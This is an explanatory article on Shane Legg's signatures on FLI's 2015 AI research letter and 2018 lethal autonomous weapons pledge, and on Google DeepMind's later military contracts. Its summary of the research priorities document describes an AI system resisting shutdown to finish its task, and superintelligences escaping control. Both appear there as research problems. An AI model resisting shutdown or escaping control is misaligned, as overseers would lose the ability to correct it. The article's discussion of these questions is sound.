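# Shane Legg's signatures on the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI letter and 2018 autonomous weapons pledge

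## What did Shane Legg sign in January 2015?

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand and one of the three founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in January 2014. He has signed two public documents from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The first, an open letter of January 2015, recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", meaning AI that reliably does what people want and is good for society, but places no obligation on those who signed it. The second, from July 2018, is a pledge to take no part in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human intervention.

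### Legg's background and early views

Legg began his research career on a machine learning project at the University of Waikato, according to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a list of conference participants. After a master's degree in Auckland and some years of commercial work, he took a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter. In June 2008 he defended his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", which concerns AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI combines a method for predicting any sequence of data with a rule for choosing actions. It would learn to behave optimally in an extremely wide range of environments, but it cannot be built because it would need infinite computing power. Legg used it to define intelligence formally and to look for limits. One result, according to the abstract in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008),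 published by his university, USI, is that simple but extremely powerful AI algorithms cannot exist. He ended the thesis by speculating about whether highly intelligent machines might arrive in the foreseeable future, and what that would mean.

Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He is now its chief AGI scientist, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can. Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika also lead the DeepMind Institute, which opened in September 2026 to study AGI's effects on society.

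Legg was worried about AI well before the letter. In a written interview in June 2011, one of a series in which various experts answered the same questions, he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. The interviewer also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For the latter he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. That range applies only to badly built AI, as the question assumed. He also gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, if no global catastrophe got in the way.

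In other answers, Legg said he wanted much more money for work on AI risk, but he thought the bigger obstacle was cultural, because serious study of the subject would "remain fringe" until people believed that human-level AI might come within their lifetimes. He also worried that if mainstream researchers became concerned, large companies or governments might secretly panic and begin an arms race. He thought some theoretical questions were worth working on early, but he was sceptical about trying to prove AI safe before anybody knew how AGI would work, because such abstract analysis would be "very shaky".

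### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI was founded in 2014. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* names the people behind it as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. At the time it was a volunteer organisation focused mainly on the risk from human-level AI, according to the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015).

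From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Roughly 70 researchers came. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. Legg attended, and FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists him and the other two DeepMind founders on the eleven-member scientific organising committee. He also sat on the panel for a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about the idea that a machine might improve itself quickly and repeatedly until it far surpassed people. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke in that session, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest campaigners on AI risk, was also on the panel. The programme links to slides from several speakers but does not record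 what the panellists said, so Legg's contribution is unknown.

The letter circulated at the conference, as a participant noted on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015), and was public within a week. On 11 January, Galef (2015) announced it for FLI in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre, published its own notice the same day. More than 70 researchers had signed by then, including all three DeepMind founders, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). FLI's page for the letter is now dated 28 October 2015, months after the letter first appeared. FLI's page on the January conference also has an October date, so the institute most likely reposted its older material that autumn.

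Legg was among the first to sign the letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its reprint in AI Magazine, lists the earliest signatories in the order they signed, and he is seventh, between Hassabis and Suleyman. Seven of the first eight had served on the organising committee. The magazine's suggested citation, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), names Legg as one of ten authors, but those are the first ten names on the list of signatories, so the citation is not evidence that he drafted any of the letter.

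### What the letter argues

The letter is four paragraphs long, and its full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page. Its argument is roughly as follows.

For about twenty years, AI researchers had concentrated on intelligent agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. "Intelligence" here means, colloquially, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Shared theory, more data and more processing power had brought successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and self-driving vehicles. Once such abilities become commercially useful, even a small improvement in performance is worth a lot of money, which attracts investment that pays for further improvements and, in turn, attracts more investment. AI's effect on society will therefore probably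 grow. The signatories thought the benefits could be huge and did not rule out an end to disease and poverty, but they also saw "potential pitfalls".

From this the signatories concluded that researchers should work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. Most of the field's techniques had been "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning they could serve bad ends as well as good ones. The signatories recommended more research into making AI robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They added that the work would need lawyers, economists and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and that some of it could begin immediately.

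The letter does not call for a pause or for regulation, and it sets no budget, deadline or duty for any signatory or company. It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or weapons, or use the word "risk". The central clause also does not specify whose wishes count as "ours", so a system could satisfy it by doing exactly what its owner wants and still be bad for everyone else.

### The research priorities document

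Most of the letter's substance is in an attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which Dewey (2015) listed as an Oxford working paper that January. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divides the work into short-term and long-term questions. Stuart Russell, the first author, is a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

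The short-term economic questions are about jobs, inequality and markets, including which occupations machines will take over, in what order, and whether a basic income would help. The legal questions begin with what liability law should look like for self-driving cars. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths.

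The computer science comes under four headings. One is verification, which means trying to prove that a system meets its formal specification. The model case is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against such a specification. A proof of this kind has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still go wrong if the assumptions φ are false in the real world or the requirements ψ were the wrong ones.

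Validity mainly concerns the second of these failures. The example, from Russell's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this sort of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

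Security means keeping attackers from manipulating a system, for instance by writing software with fewer flaws like Heartbleed, a bug found in 2014. Control means people can step in once a system is running, as when a self-driving car hands the wheel back to its driver.

Russell and colleagues then go through the same four headings for AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that a non-negligible chance of such AI justifies a modest research effort, just as a non-negligible chance of fire justifies home insurance, but they do not claim that it is near. The section on control describes a problem that has since become central to AI safety. A system that is choosing the best way to finish a task has a reason to prevent anybody from switching it off, since it cannot finish once it is off. They want research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist. They also quote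 a Stanford study on whether superintelligences might escape control and "threaten humanity", alongside an expert panel that was mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion. The attachment therefore includes Legg's 2011 worry as a research topic but does not give it a probability.

Russell and colleagues devote one paragraph to autonomous weapons, in which they raise questions without answering them. They ask whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law. If states should ban them, they ask whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough and the ban enforced. If the weapons are permissible, they ask how armed forces should fit them into the chain of command so that particular people stay responsible. They also ask what "meaningful human control" over a weapon means, and whether these weapons would make wars easier to start, or start them by accident. Elsewhere they list autonomous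 weapons, along with self-driving vehicles and automated trading, among the systems whose spread has increased interest in strong guarantees of reliability. A researcher could therefore sign the letter and still work on making weapons more reliable. Legg did not rule out such work for himself until he signed the 2018 pledge.

The acknowledgements name Hassabis among those who gave feedback, but not Legg or Suleyman. The list ends with "many others", and the document also credits input from people at the conference. Legg may well have commented on it, but there is no sign that he shaped it.

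### Reception

Much of the press treated the letter as an alarm. Gizmodo called it a "Letter of Warning", though the writer explained in the article that the signatories did not want to ban AI research. The writer also said they asked for "responsible oversight", which is not in the letter. The computer scientist Michael Littman complained of "harrowing headlines" and dismissed the idea of machines enslaving humanity as science fiction that will likely never arrive (Littman, 2015).

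The angriest reply, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused other journalists of lying about it. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who had contributed to both documents, told the magazine that the aim was to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems. He said superintelligence was one thing to worry about, but "not that big of a worry for us". Musk then gave $10 million for research grants that FLI would administer, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. In an update, the Popular Science writer admitted to having underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. That correction seems fair, because although the headlines misrepresented the letter's text, they were closer to what some of its organisers had in mind.

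The signatories held very different views on AI. One of them, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, regarded human-level AI as a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, according to Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015). Yoshua Bengio, another signatory and leading figure in machine learning, told the magazine that the fear-mongering was what worried people in his field. Yudkowsky, who also signed, held in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) that the most important questions about AI were about superintelligence, though he added that this did not mean he expected superintelligence soon.

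The list also kept growing. It had nearly 7,000 names when AI Magazine went to press at the end of 2015, and FLI's page gives the total as over 8,000 in its text and 11,251 on the counter at the top.

Because so many different people signed the letter, a signature is weak evidence about any one of them. It would suggest a fear of extinction only if researchers with that fear were much more likely to sign than those without it, and there is little sign of such a gap among the well-known names. A list of those who declined would help, but nobody published one. The founder of an AI company could also sign without changing anything the company did, and the text is flattering about the field's prospects.

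Legg's place on the organising committee is better evidence because it took some effort, but Selman was also on the committee and was not much troubled by superintelligence. The 2011 interview is still the best source for what Legg believed. The letter shows that he was now prepared to back the subject in public, beside his co-founders and a good part of the AI establishment, four years after describing it as a fringe concern. He kept up the connection with FLI, and the programme of its next big AI conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, lists him as giving a talk and sitting on a panel about technical safety research.

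## What did the 2018 pledge commit Legg and DeepMind to?

When Legg signed FLI's pledge in July 2018, he promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind made the same promise as an organisation. The pledge does not define "support", so it is unclear whether it also forbids selling general-purpose AI to an armed force that might build such a weapon.

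### DeepMind's and Google's earlier rules

DeepMind already had a rule broader than the pledge. The terms of its 2014 sale to Google ruled out any use of its technology "for military or intelligence purposes", in Hassabis's words, quoted in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, left in June 2026 over Google's agreement with the Pentagon. In the TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) put it to Hassabis that the contract had barred Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hassabis defended the later change of policy and did not dispute that description. Neither account reproduces the contract, so it is unclear whether the ban had exceptions or an expiry date.

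Google's own rule came out of a staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. About a dozen resigned, and Google's leaders decided not to renew the contract when it expired in 2019, according to Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI*.

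In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which had a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". The weapons clause, which Turner's longer essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes, ruled out designing or deploying AI for any weapon with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them.

That clause covered human-controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones, so it went further than the pledge in that respect. But it applied only to what Google itself designed or deployed, and its "principal purpose" wording allowed general-purpose tools with military customers. Defense One reported that Google's cloud division was still seeking Pentagon business that summer. Google could also change its principles at any time, and it removed the weapons clause in February 2025. Legg's pledge was a personal promise, so a change in his employer's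 policy did not release him from it.

### The letters of 2015 and 2017

Before the pledge, Hassabis had signed two appeals to governments about autonomous weapons. AI and robotics researchers announced the first, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The letter, which is on the Future of Life Institute's website, covers weapons such as armed quadcopters that could search for and kill people who met certain criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

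The researchers' main worry was an arms race. Autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so if one major power pushed ahead, others would follow and mass production would make the weapons cheap. The weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords and become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The researchers also feared a public backlash against AI that would cost society some of its benefits. They mentioned the argument that the machines could spare their owner's soldiers, and the reply that this would make it easier to go to war. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

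The second appeal, from August 2017, is the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. The convention is the treaty under which states were discussing these weapons. This time the signatories were founders of AI and robotics companies. They regretted that a first meeting of government experts had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. They urged governments to find ways to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but did not explicitly ask for a ban.

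Legg's name is missing from the published selections of the 2015 letter's notable signatories, including one from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) that names Hassabis. But the letter has 34,378 signatures in all, so Legg may well have signed it, and the 2018 pledge was not necessarily his first signature on the subject. The evidence for 2017 is firmer because Stop Killer Robots' *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* gives the full list of signatories at the time of issue, and only Hassabis and Suleyman appear for DeepMind. Legg was eligible as a founder, and nobody has explained his absence. It may mean only that two founders seemed enough.

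### What the signatories promised

FLI president Max Tegmark announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at IJCAI in Stockholm, according to the institute's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). FLI's page for the pledge is dated 6 June.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* begins by stating that AI will play a growing part in military systems and that people need to distinguish "between acceptable and unacceptable uses". The signatories therefore accept that some military uses of AI may be legitimate.

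The signatories then make the moral claim that people should never hand "the decision to take a human life" over to a machine. They argue that if a machine decides to kill, either nobody is culpable or the blame falls on people who did not make the decision. This objection would still hold if machines became more accurate than soldiers. It would also hold if a law made commanders answerable for whatever their machines did, since commanders would still be taking the blame for decisions they did not make.

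The pragmatic claim is that these weapons would be dangerously destabilising for every country and individual. Attackers would be in less danger, victims would find it harder to tell who was responsible, and killing would take less effort. The signatories thought this would suit oppressive governments, especially if they linked the weapons to surveillance data. They also feared that one group acting alone could start an arms race that the world lacked the technical tools and institutions to manage.

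The pledge describes autonomous weapons as quite different from nuclear, chemical and biological ones. In the press release, however, Tegmark called them "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and wanted the world to deal with them "in the same way". These views are compatible, since two kinds of weapon can deserve the same ban even if one is much harder to police.

The pledge calls on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against autonomous weapons. The signatories say that none currently exist, so they will hold themselves to a high standard and "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

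The pledge sets no end date. Because the signatories present their promise as a response to the lack of laws against autonomous weapons, one of them could argue that an effective treaty would end it, but such a treaty would forbid much the same conduct. A national law allowing the weapons would not release anyone, since it would not fill that gap.

The pledge has no provisions for monitoring, penalties or withdrawal. The signatories did not promise to disclose their military work, protest against their employer's, or resign.

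The pledge also gives little detail about which weapons it covers, describing them as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". In the press release, Conn defined a lethal autonomous weapon more precisely, as one that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. She excluded the drones of the time, because humans controlled them, and systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human. These exclusions are good evidence of what the organisers meant, but they are not in the text that Legg signed.

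### Who signed

About 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and more than 160 organisations from 36 countries supported the pledge at its launch. "Google DeepMind" is the first organisation on the Future of Life Institute's list, and Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman are the first three individuals, followed by Elon Musk.

Google did not sign the pledge as an organisation, and neither did Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM or OpenAI. Most of the companies that signed were small, and probably few had much military business to lose. Some senior people at Google, including Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, and Jay Yagnik, a vice president, signed as individuals, which did not commit the company. Google could therefore sell DeepMind's technology for use in autonomous weapons without breaking a pledge of its own, even if the sale put DeepMind in breach.

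In 2018, "Google DeepMind" meant the laboratory that Legg had co-founded, and Conn was already using the name in her press release. Since 2023 it has meant a larger unit that also includes the former Google Brain. The pledge has no provision for mergers, but it presumably still applies, since the merged unit kept the name and Hassabis still runs it. Researchers who came from Google Brain had no part in making the pledge unless they signed as individuals.

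### What counts as participating or supporting

The pledge clearly rules out writing the targeting software for a drone that finds people and shoots them without anyone approving the shot, because an engineer who did so would be participating in the development of a lethal autonomous weapon. If the software only suggested targets and an officer decided whether to fire, the drone would fall outside FLI's definition and the pledge would allow the engineer to work on it.

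It is harder to say whether the pledge rules out selling a general-purpose AI model to an armed force that may build it into such a drone. The seller has not designed a weapon, and the model is not a weapon, so the ban on "trade" does not obviously apply. The seller would be participating only if its staff helped adapt the model for the drone. If they did not, the answer depends on whether the sale counts as "support".

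There are at least three ways to read that word:

- **Approval:** A signatory supports a weapon only by endorsing it or intending to help it along. This seems too lenient, because a company could keep its promise simply by never asking what its customers were doing.
- **Any help at all:** A signatory supports a weapon by doing anything that makes it easier to build. This seems too strict, because a published paper on image recognition would break the promise, and many of the researchers who signed could hardly have continued their careers.
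- **Knowing help:** A signatory supports a weapon by giving substantial help while knowing, or having good reason to expect, that it will go into such a weapon.

The last reading is the most sensible. It gives "support" a meaning beyond "participate" without treating the whole field as off limits. Under this reading, whether a sale breaks the pledge depends on the buyer's plans and the terms of the contract. A signatory could sell to an army that had shown no interest in autonomous weapons, but selling to one that was openly developing them, under a contract that did not rule out that use, would probably break the pledge.

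Defense One pointed out in 2018 that the pledge did not prevent DeepMind from working for the military, or even from using a neural network like the one in AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, to classify images. However, the terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale, if they still held, would have ruled out such work.

The pledge is least clear about people who stay at a company that makes such a sale. Those who work on the weapon itself are participating, but it is unclear whether others who build the model are supporting what the customer does with it. Turner argues that they are, and he names Legg among the signatories he has in mind. In his view, people support the development of autonomous weapons if they choose to keep building AI for a company that supplies it to a military wanting such weapons and that has given up its power to restrict their use. He writes that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility"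 in response to the defence that failing to prohibit a use is different from actively supporting it.

His argument is stronger for some employees than for others. A chief scientist helps decide what a laboratory builds, while a junior researcher may work on something that never reaches the military customer. An employee who stays may also be able to argue against the sale from inside, though Turner doubts this achieves much. The signatories never promised to resign, so treating resignation as the only way to keep their word goes too far.

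Lucy Suchman, a Lancaster University professor who signed the pledge, described a more practical standard when it came out. She told the Guardian, as relayed by Common Dreams (2018), that she would track how others later used her technologies, speak out against using them to automate target recognition, and refuse to advise on or directly help with such work. A signatory could meet this standard without leaving, but it would be hard to meet while saying nothing. Turner's position is fairly close to hers, because he accepts a public explanation of why staying is consistent with the pledge as an honest alternative to quitting.

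### Doubts about definition and enforcement

Even the pledge's apparently clear ban on building the weapons depends on being able to tell which weapons are autonomous. A report in The Verge, carried by MacSurfer (2018), gave the example of a gun turret that picks out people to shoot but waits for a human to approve each shot. If the human approves every shot without thinking, the machine is in effect deciding who dies. But because the turret has a person "in the loop", it falls outside FLI's definition, and a signatory could work on it without breaking the letter of the pledge.

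Paul Scharre, a military analyst who has written a book on AI and warfare, told The Verge that most governments already agreed with the pledge's main promise. At least 30 nations had human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend against rockets and missiles. He thought the real debate was about "the middle space" and found the press release somewhat ambiguous on it. Conn's exclusion of defensive systems covers missile interceptors, but a system that automatically shoots down crewed aircraft would also be defensive and would kill people.

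Enforcement also looked difficult. The Verge noted that the technology was already widespread and that the countries doing most to develop it, such as the United States and China, had no real incentive to stop. Scharre did not expect the pledge to affect international policy. He thought AI researchers were not making a sustained effort to explain their concerns to policymakers.

The organisers were counting on stigma. In an interview relayed by Common Dreams, Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pledge and FLI's January 2015 letter on AI research, pointed to land mines as a precedent. American companies stopped making them even though the United States never signed the treaty against them, and he credited international treaties and public shaming. In a more recent example, dozens of AI and robotics experts had boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over its reported work with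 a defence firm on "AI-based" missiles, as Meyer (2018) recounts in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*. The university denied that it was building killer robots and promised not to work on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The protests over Project Maven had also got results within months.

These examples show that pressure can work without a court to enforce it, but the conditions were favourable. A treaty covered land mines but not autonomous weapons. At KAIST and Google, people knew about a particular project and could threaten to withdraw their labour or cooperation. An autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, which armed forces can keep secret. Shaming is likely to be much less effective against such weapons, unless signatories inside the companies can find out how customers use their models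 and are willing to talk about it.

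## Can the pledge be squared with Google's military work?

Google's military work is hard to square with DeepMind's pledge, but Legg's case is less clear. In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. According to press reports, the contract has no binding ban on using them in autonomous weapons. DeepMind, which builds Gemini, signed the 2018 pledge as an organisation. Legg signed as an individual, and nothing public connects him with the contract.

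### The 2024 staff letter

DeepMind's technology was reaching armed forces well before 2026. TIME reported in 2024 that Google's cloud business had bundled it into products for governments and militaries, including Israel's. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, objected that military work went against the laboratory's mission and Google's own AI Principles. They asked DeepMind's leaders to find out whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to prevent such access in future. Three months later, Google had done none of this, according to four people who spoke to TIME.

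Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. Enforcing those terms depends on Google noticing when a customer breaks them, and several Google workers told TIME that the company could see little of what its government customers did.

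DeepMind had also lost much of its power to refuse military work. Its leaders tried to win more autonomy from Google in 2021 but failed, and DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023. The leaders had hoped an independent ethics board would govern the use of their technology, but it met only once. "I do think this isn't really our decision any more," one employee told TIME about military contracts.

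### The 2025 rewrite of Google's AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons work. Hassabis and James Manyika announced the new principles in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones. They also described a global competition over AI leadership, said that "democracies should lead", and concluded that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

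In place of the list of forbidden applications, Hassabis and Manyika promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks". TIME had pointed out in 2024 that the old principles already let Google develop potentially harmful technology if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But those principles also ruled out weapons, whatever the benefits. After the rewrite, Google could weigh the benefits and risks of a weapons project as it would for any other.

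Google would also consider whether a project needed custom research or only "general purpose, widely-available technology". Hassabis and Manyika did not say how much difference this would make, but a standard product would presumably get an easier review. The distinction matters for the pledge because Gemini is a general-purpose product.

According to Turner, Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that this could not be true, since Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis may have meant that Google's underlying values were the same, but Google had removed a published ban, and Turner is right that this was a change.

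### The Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, pressed AI companies to accept contracts allowing "all lawful" uses of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

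News broke in late April that Google had done the same. On 1 May the War Department named Google among eight companies that would put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The others were SpaceX, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks that handle secret data and, as Breaking Defense (2026) explained, the most highly classified systems. The department said the technology would help with warfighting and intelligence as well as office work.

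The Information reported that Google's contract lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The two sides agree that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and that it "should not be used for" either without "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report. However, a Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that the company opposed autonomous weaponry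 "without appropriate human oversight", which is close to the reported wording.

Legal experts told Nolan that the clause on weapons and surveillance puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He also thought OpenAI's contract gave a stronger guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract and other clauses might weaken that guarantee.

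Even if the clause were binding, it would allow more than the pledge does. If a drone chose and attacked people by itself while an officer watched a screen and could call it off, the Pentagon might regard that as appropriate oversight. But the pledge would still apply to the drone if the officer never stepped in.

Google's leaders defended the agreement in a memo to staff, saying that the company "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Google also described the arrangement as "API access to our commercial models", meaning that the customer sends requests to a standard model through a software interface. In his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner objects that this wording makes people imagine Google checking the requests. He guesses that the model runs on the government's own secure computers, where Google cannot see what anyone asks it. He has no inside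 knowledge of the set-up, but it would be odd for the military to send secret plans to an ordinary commercial data centre.

Google has turned down some weapons work. According to Tom's Hardware, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. Turner credits Google for this, but he points out that such a review works only if Google knows what a project is for. The classified agreement does not require anyone to tell Google that.

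### The dispute over the signatories

Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the agreement when news of it leaked, and one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total later reached about 1,000. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in May, DeepMind staff in Britain began campaigning for union recognition. They wanted Google to keep its AI from the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its 2018 commitment, according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership*.

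Turner, who left on 9 June and published his essay in July, aimed his criticism at the people who had signed the pledge. He thinks they have three honest options: explain publicly how staying at Google is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer stand by it and why, or quit. He does not describe any dealings with Legg.

Most of the essay is about Turner's attempts to get others to act. He wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that would advise on sensitive contracts. The body would have seven members, two from the cloud division, and could delay a deal for up to ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but the AI staff would learn of this from a yearly report. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they never gave him an assessment. Turner also hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signatory, would threaten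 to resign. Dean had publicly backed Anthropic's court case, but Turner saw no sign that he made such a threat. Turner warns that readers cannot check his accounts of private conversations.

Turner answers several objections, including that senior people do more good by staying because they can still influence decisions. He asks what their influence achieved, given that the reported contract has no binding limits. This is a fair challenge, but the contract might look the same if they had argued hard against it and lost. Turner partly allows for that possibility in his shorter article, where he writes that even if Dean and Hassabis had done everything they could, they would still have to keep their promise.

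Another objection is that nobody can be expected to speak out on every issue. Turner agrees, but makes an exception for people who have made a promise about the issue. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but says Google could then have walked away. Anthropic's experience suggests walking away was possible but expensive.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more forgiving about the defeat itself. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), he wrote that he could have accepted it if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had overruled Hassabis. But he blamed Hassabis for insisting that nothing had changed. He defended Dean, who he thought had gone further than almost anyone else.

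Dean left Google in August to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Turner updated his essay to say that Dean had now honoured the pledge, though he acknowledged that no public information tied the departure to the Pentagon. The reported facts point to an ordinary change of job. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely financial, but that could refer to many things.

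Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October. She objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, and said she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Her objection is broader than the pledge, which allows military work that does not involve autonomous weapons. Turner knew of one other person who left over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system.

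Legg has made no known public comment on the pledge, the 2025 rewrite or the Pentagon agreement. His silence does not show that he approved or that he did nothing. Turner says one senior person, whom he does not name, worked hard inside the company to stop the deal.

### Whether the promise still stands

Nobody has reported that Legg or DeepMind withdrew from the pledge. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 announcement was still on its website in April 2026, with Google DeepMind and Hassabis among the named signatories. That shows little about their current views, since the institute had no reason to remove a name unless somebody asked.

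The signatories made their pledge because there were no laws against these weapons, and there is still no treaty. In November 2026, a Geneva conference on the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without one. Countries gave themselves two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate" and that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, called the result "an empty agreement".

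The gap that the pledge was meant to fill is still there, so a signatory cannot argue that international law has replaced the pledge. The talks also make the Pentagon contract more important, because a contract that allows every lawful use allows autonomous weapons unless some other law forbids them.

### Did DeepMind break its promise?

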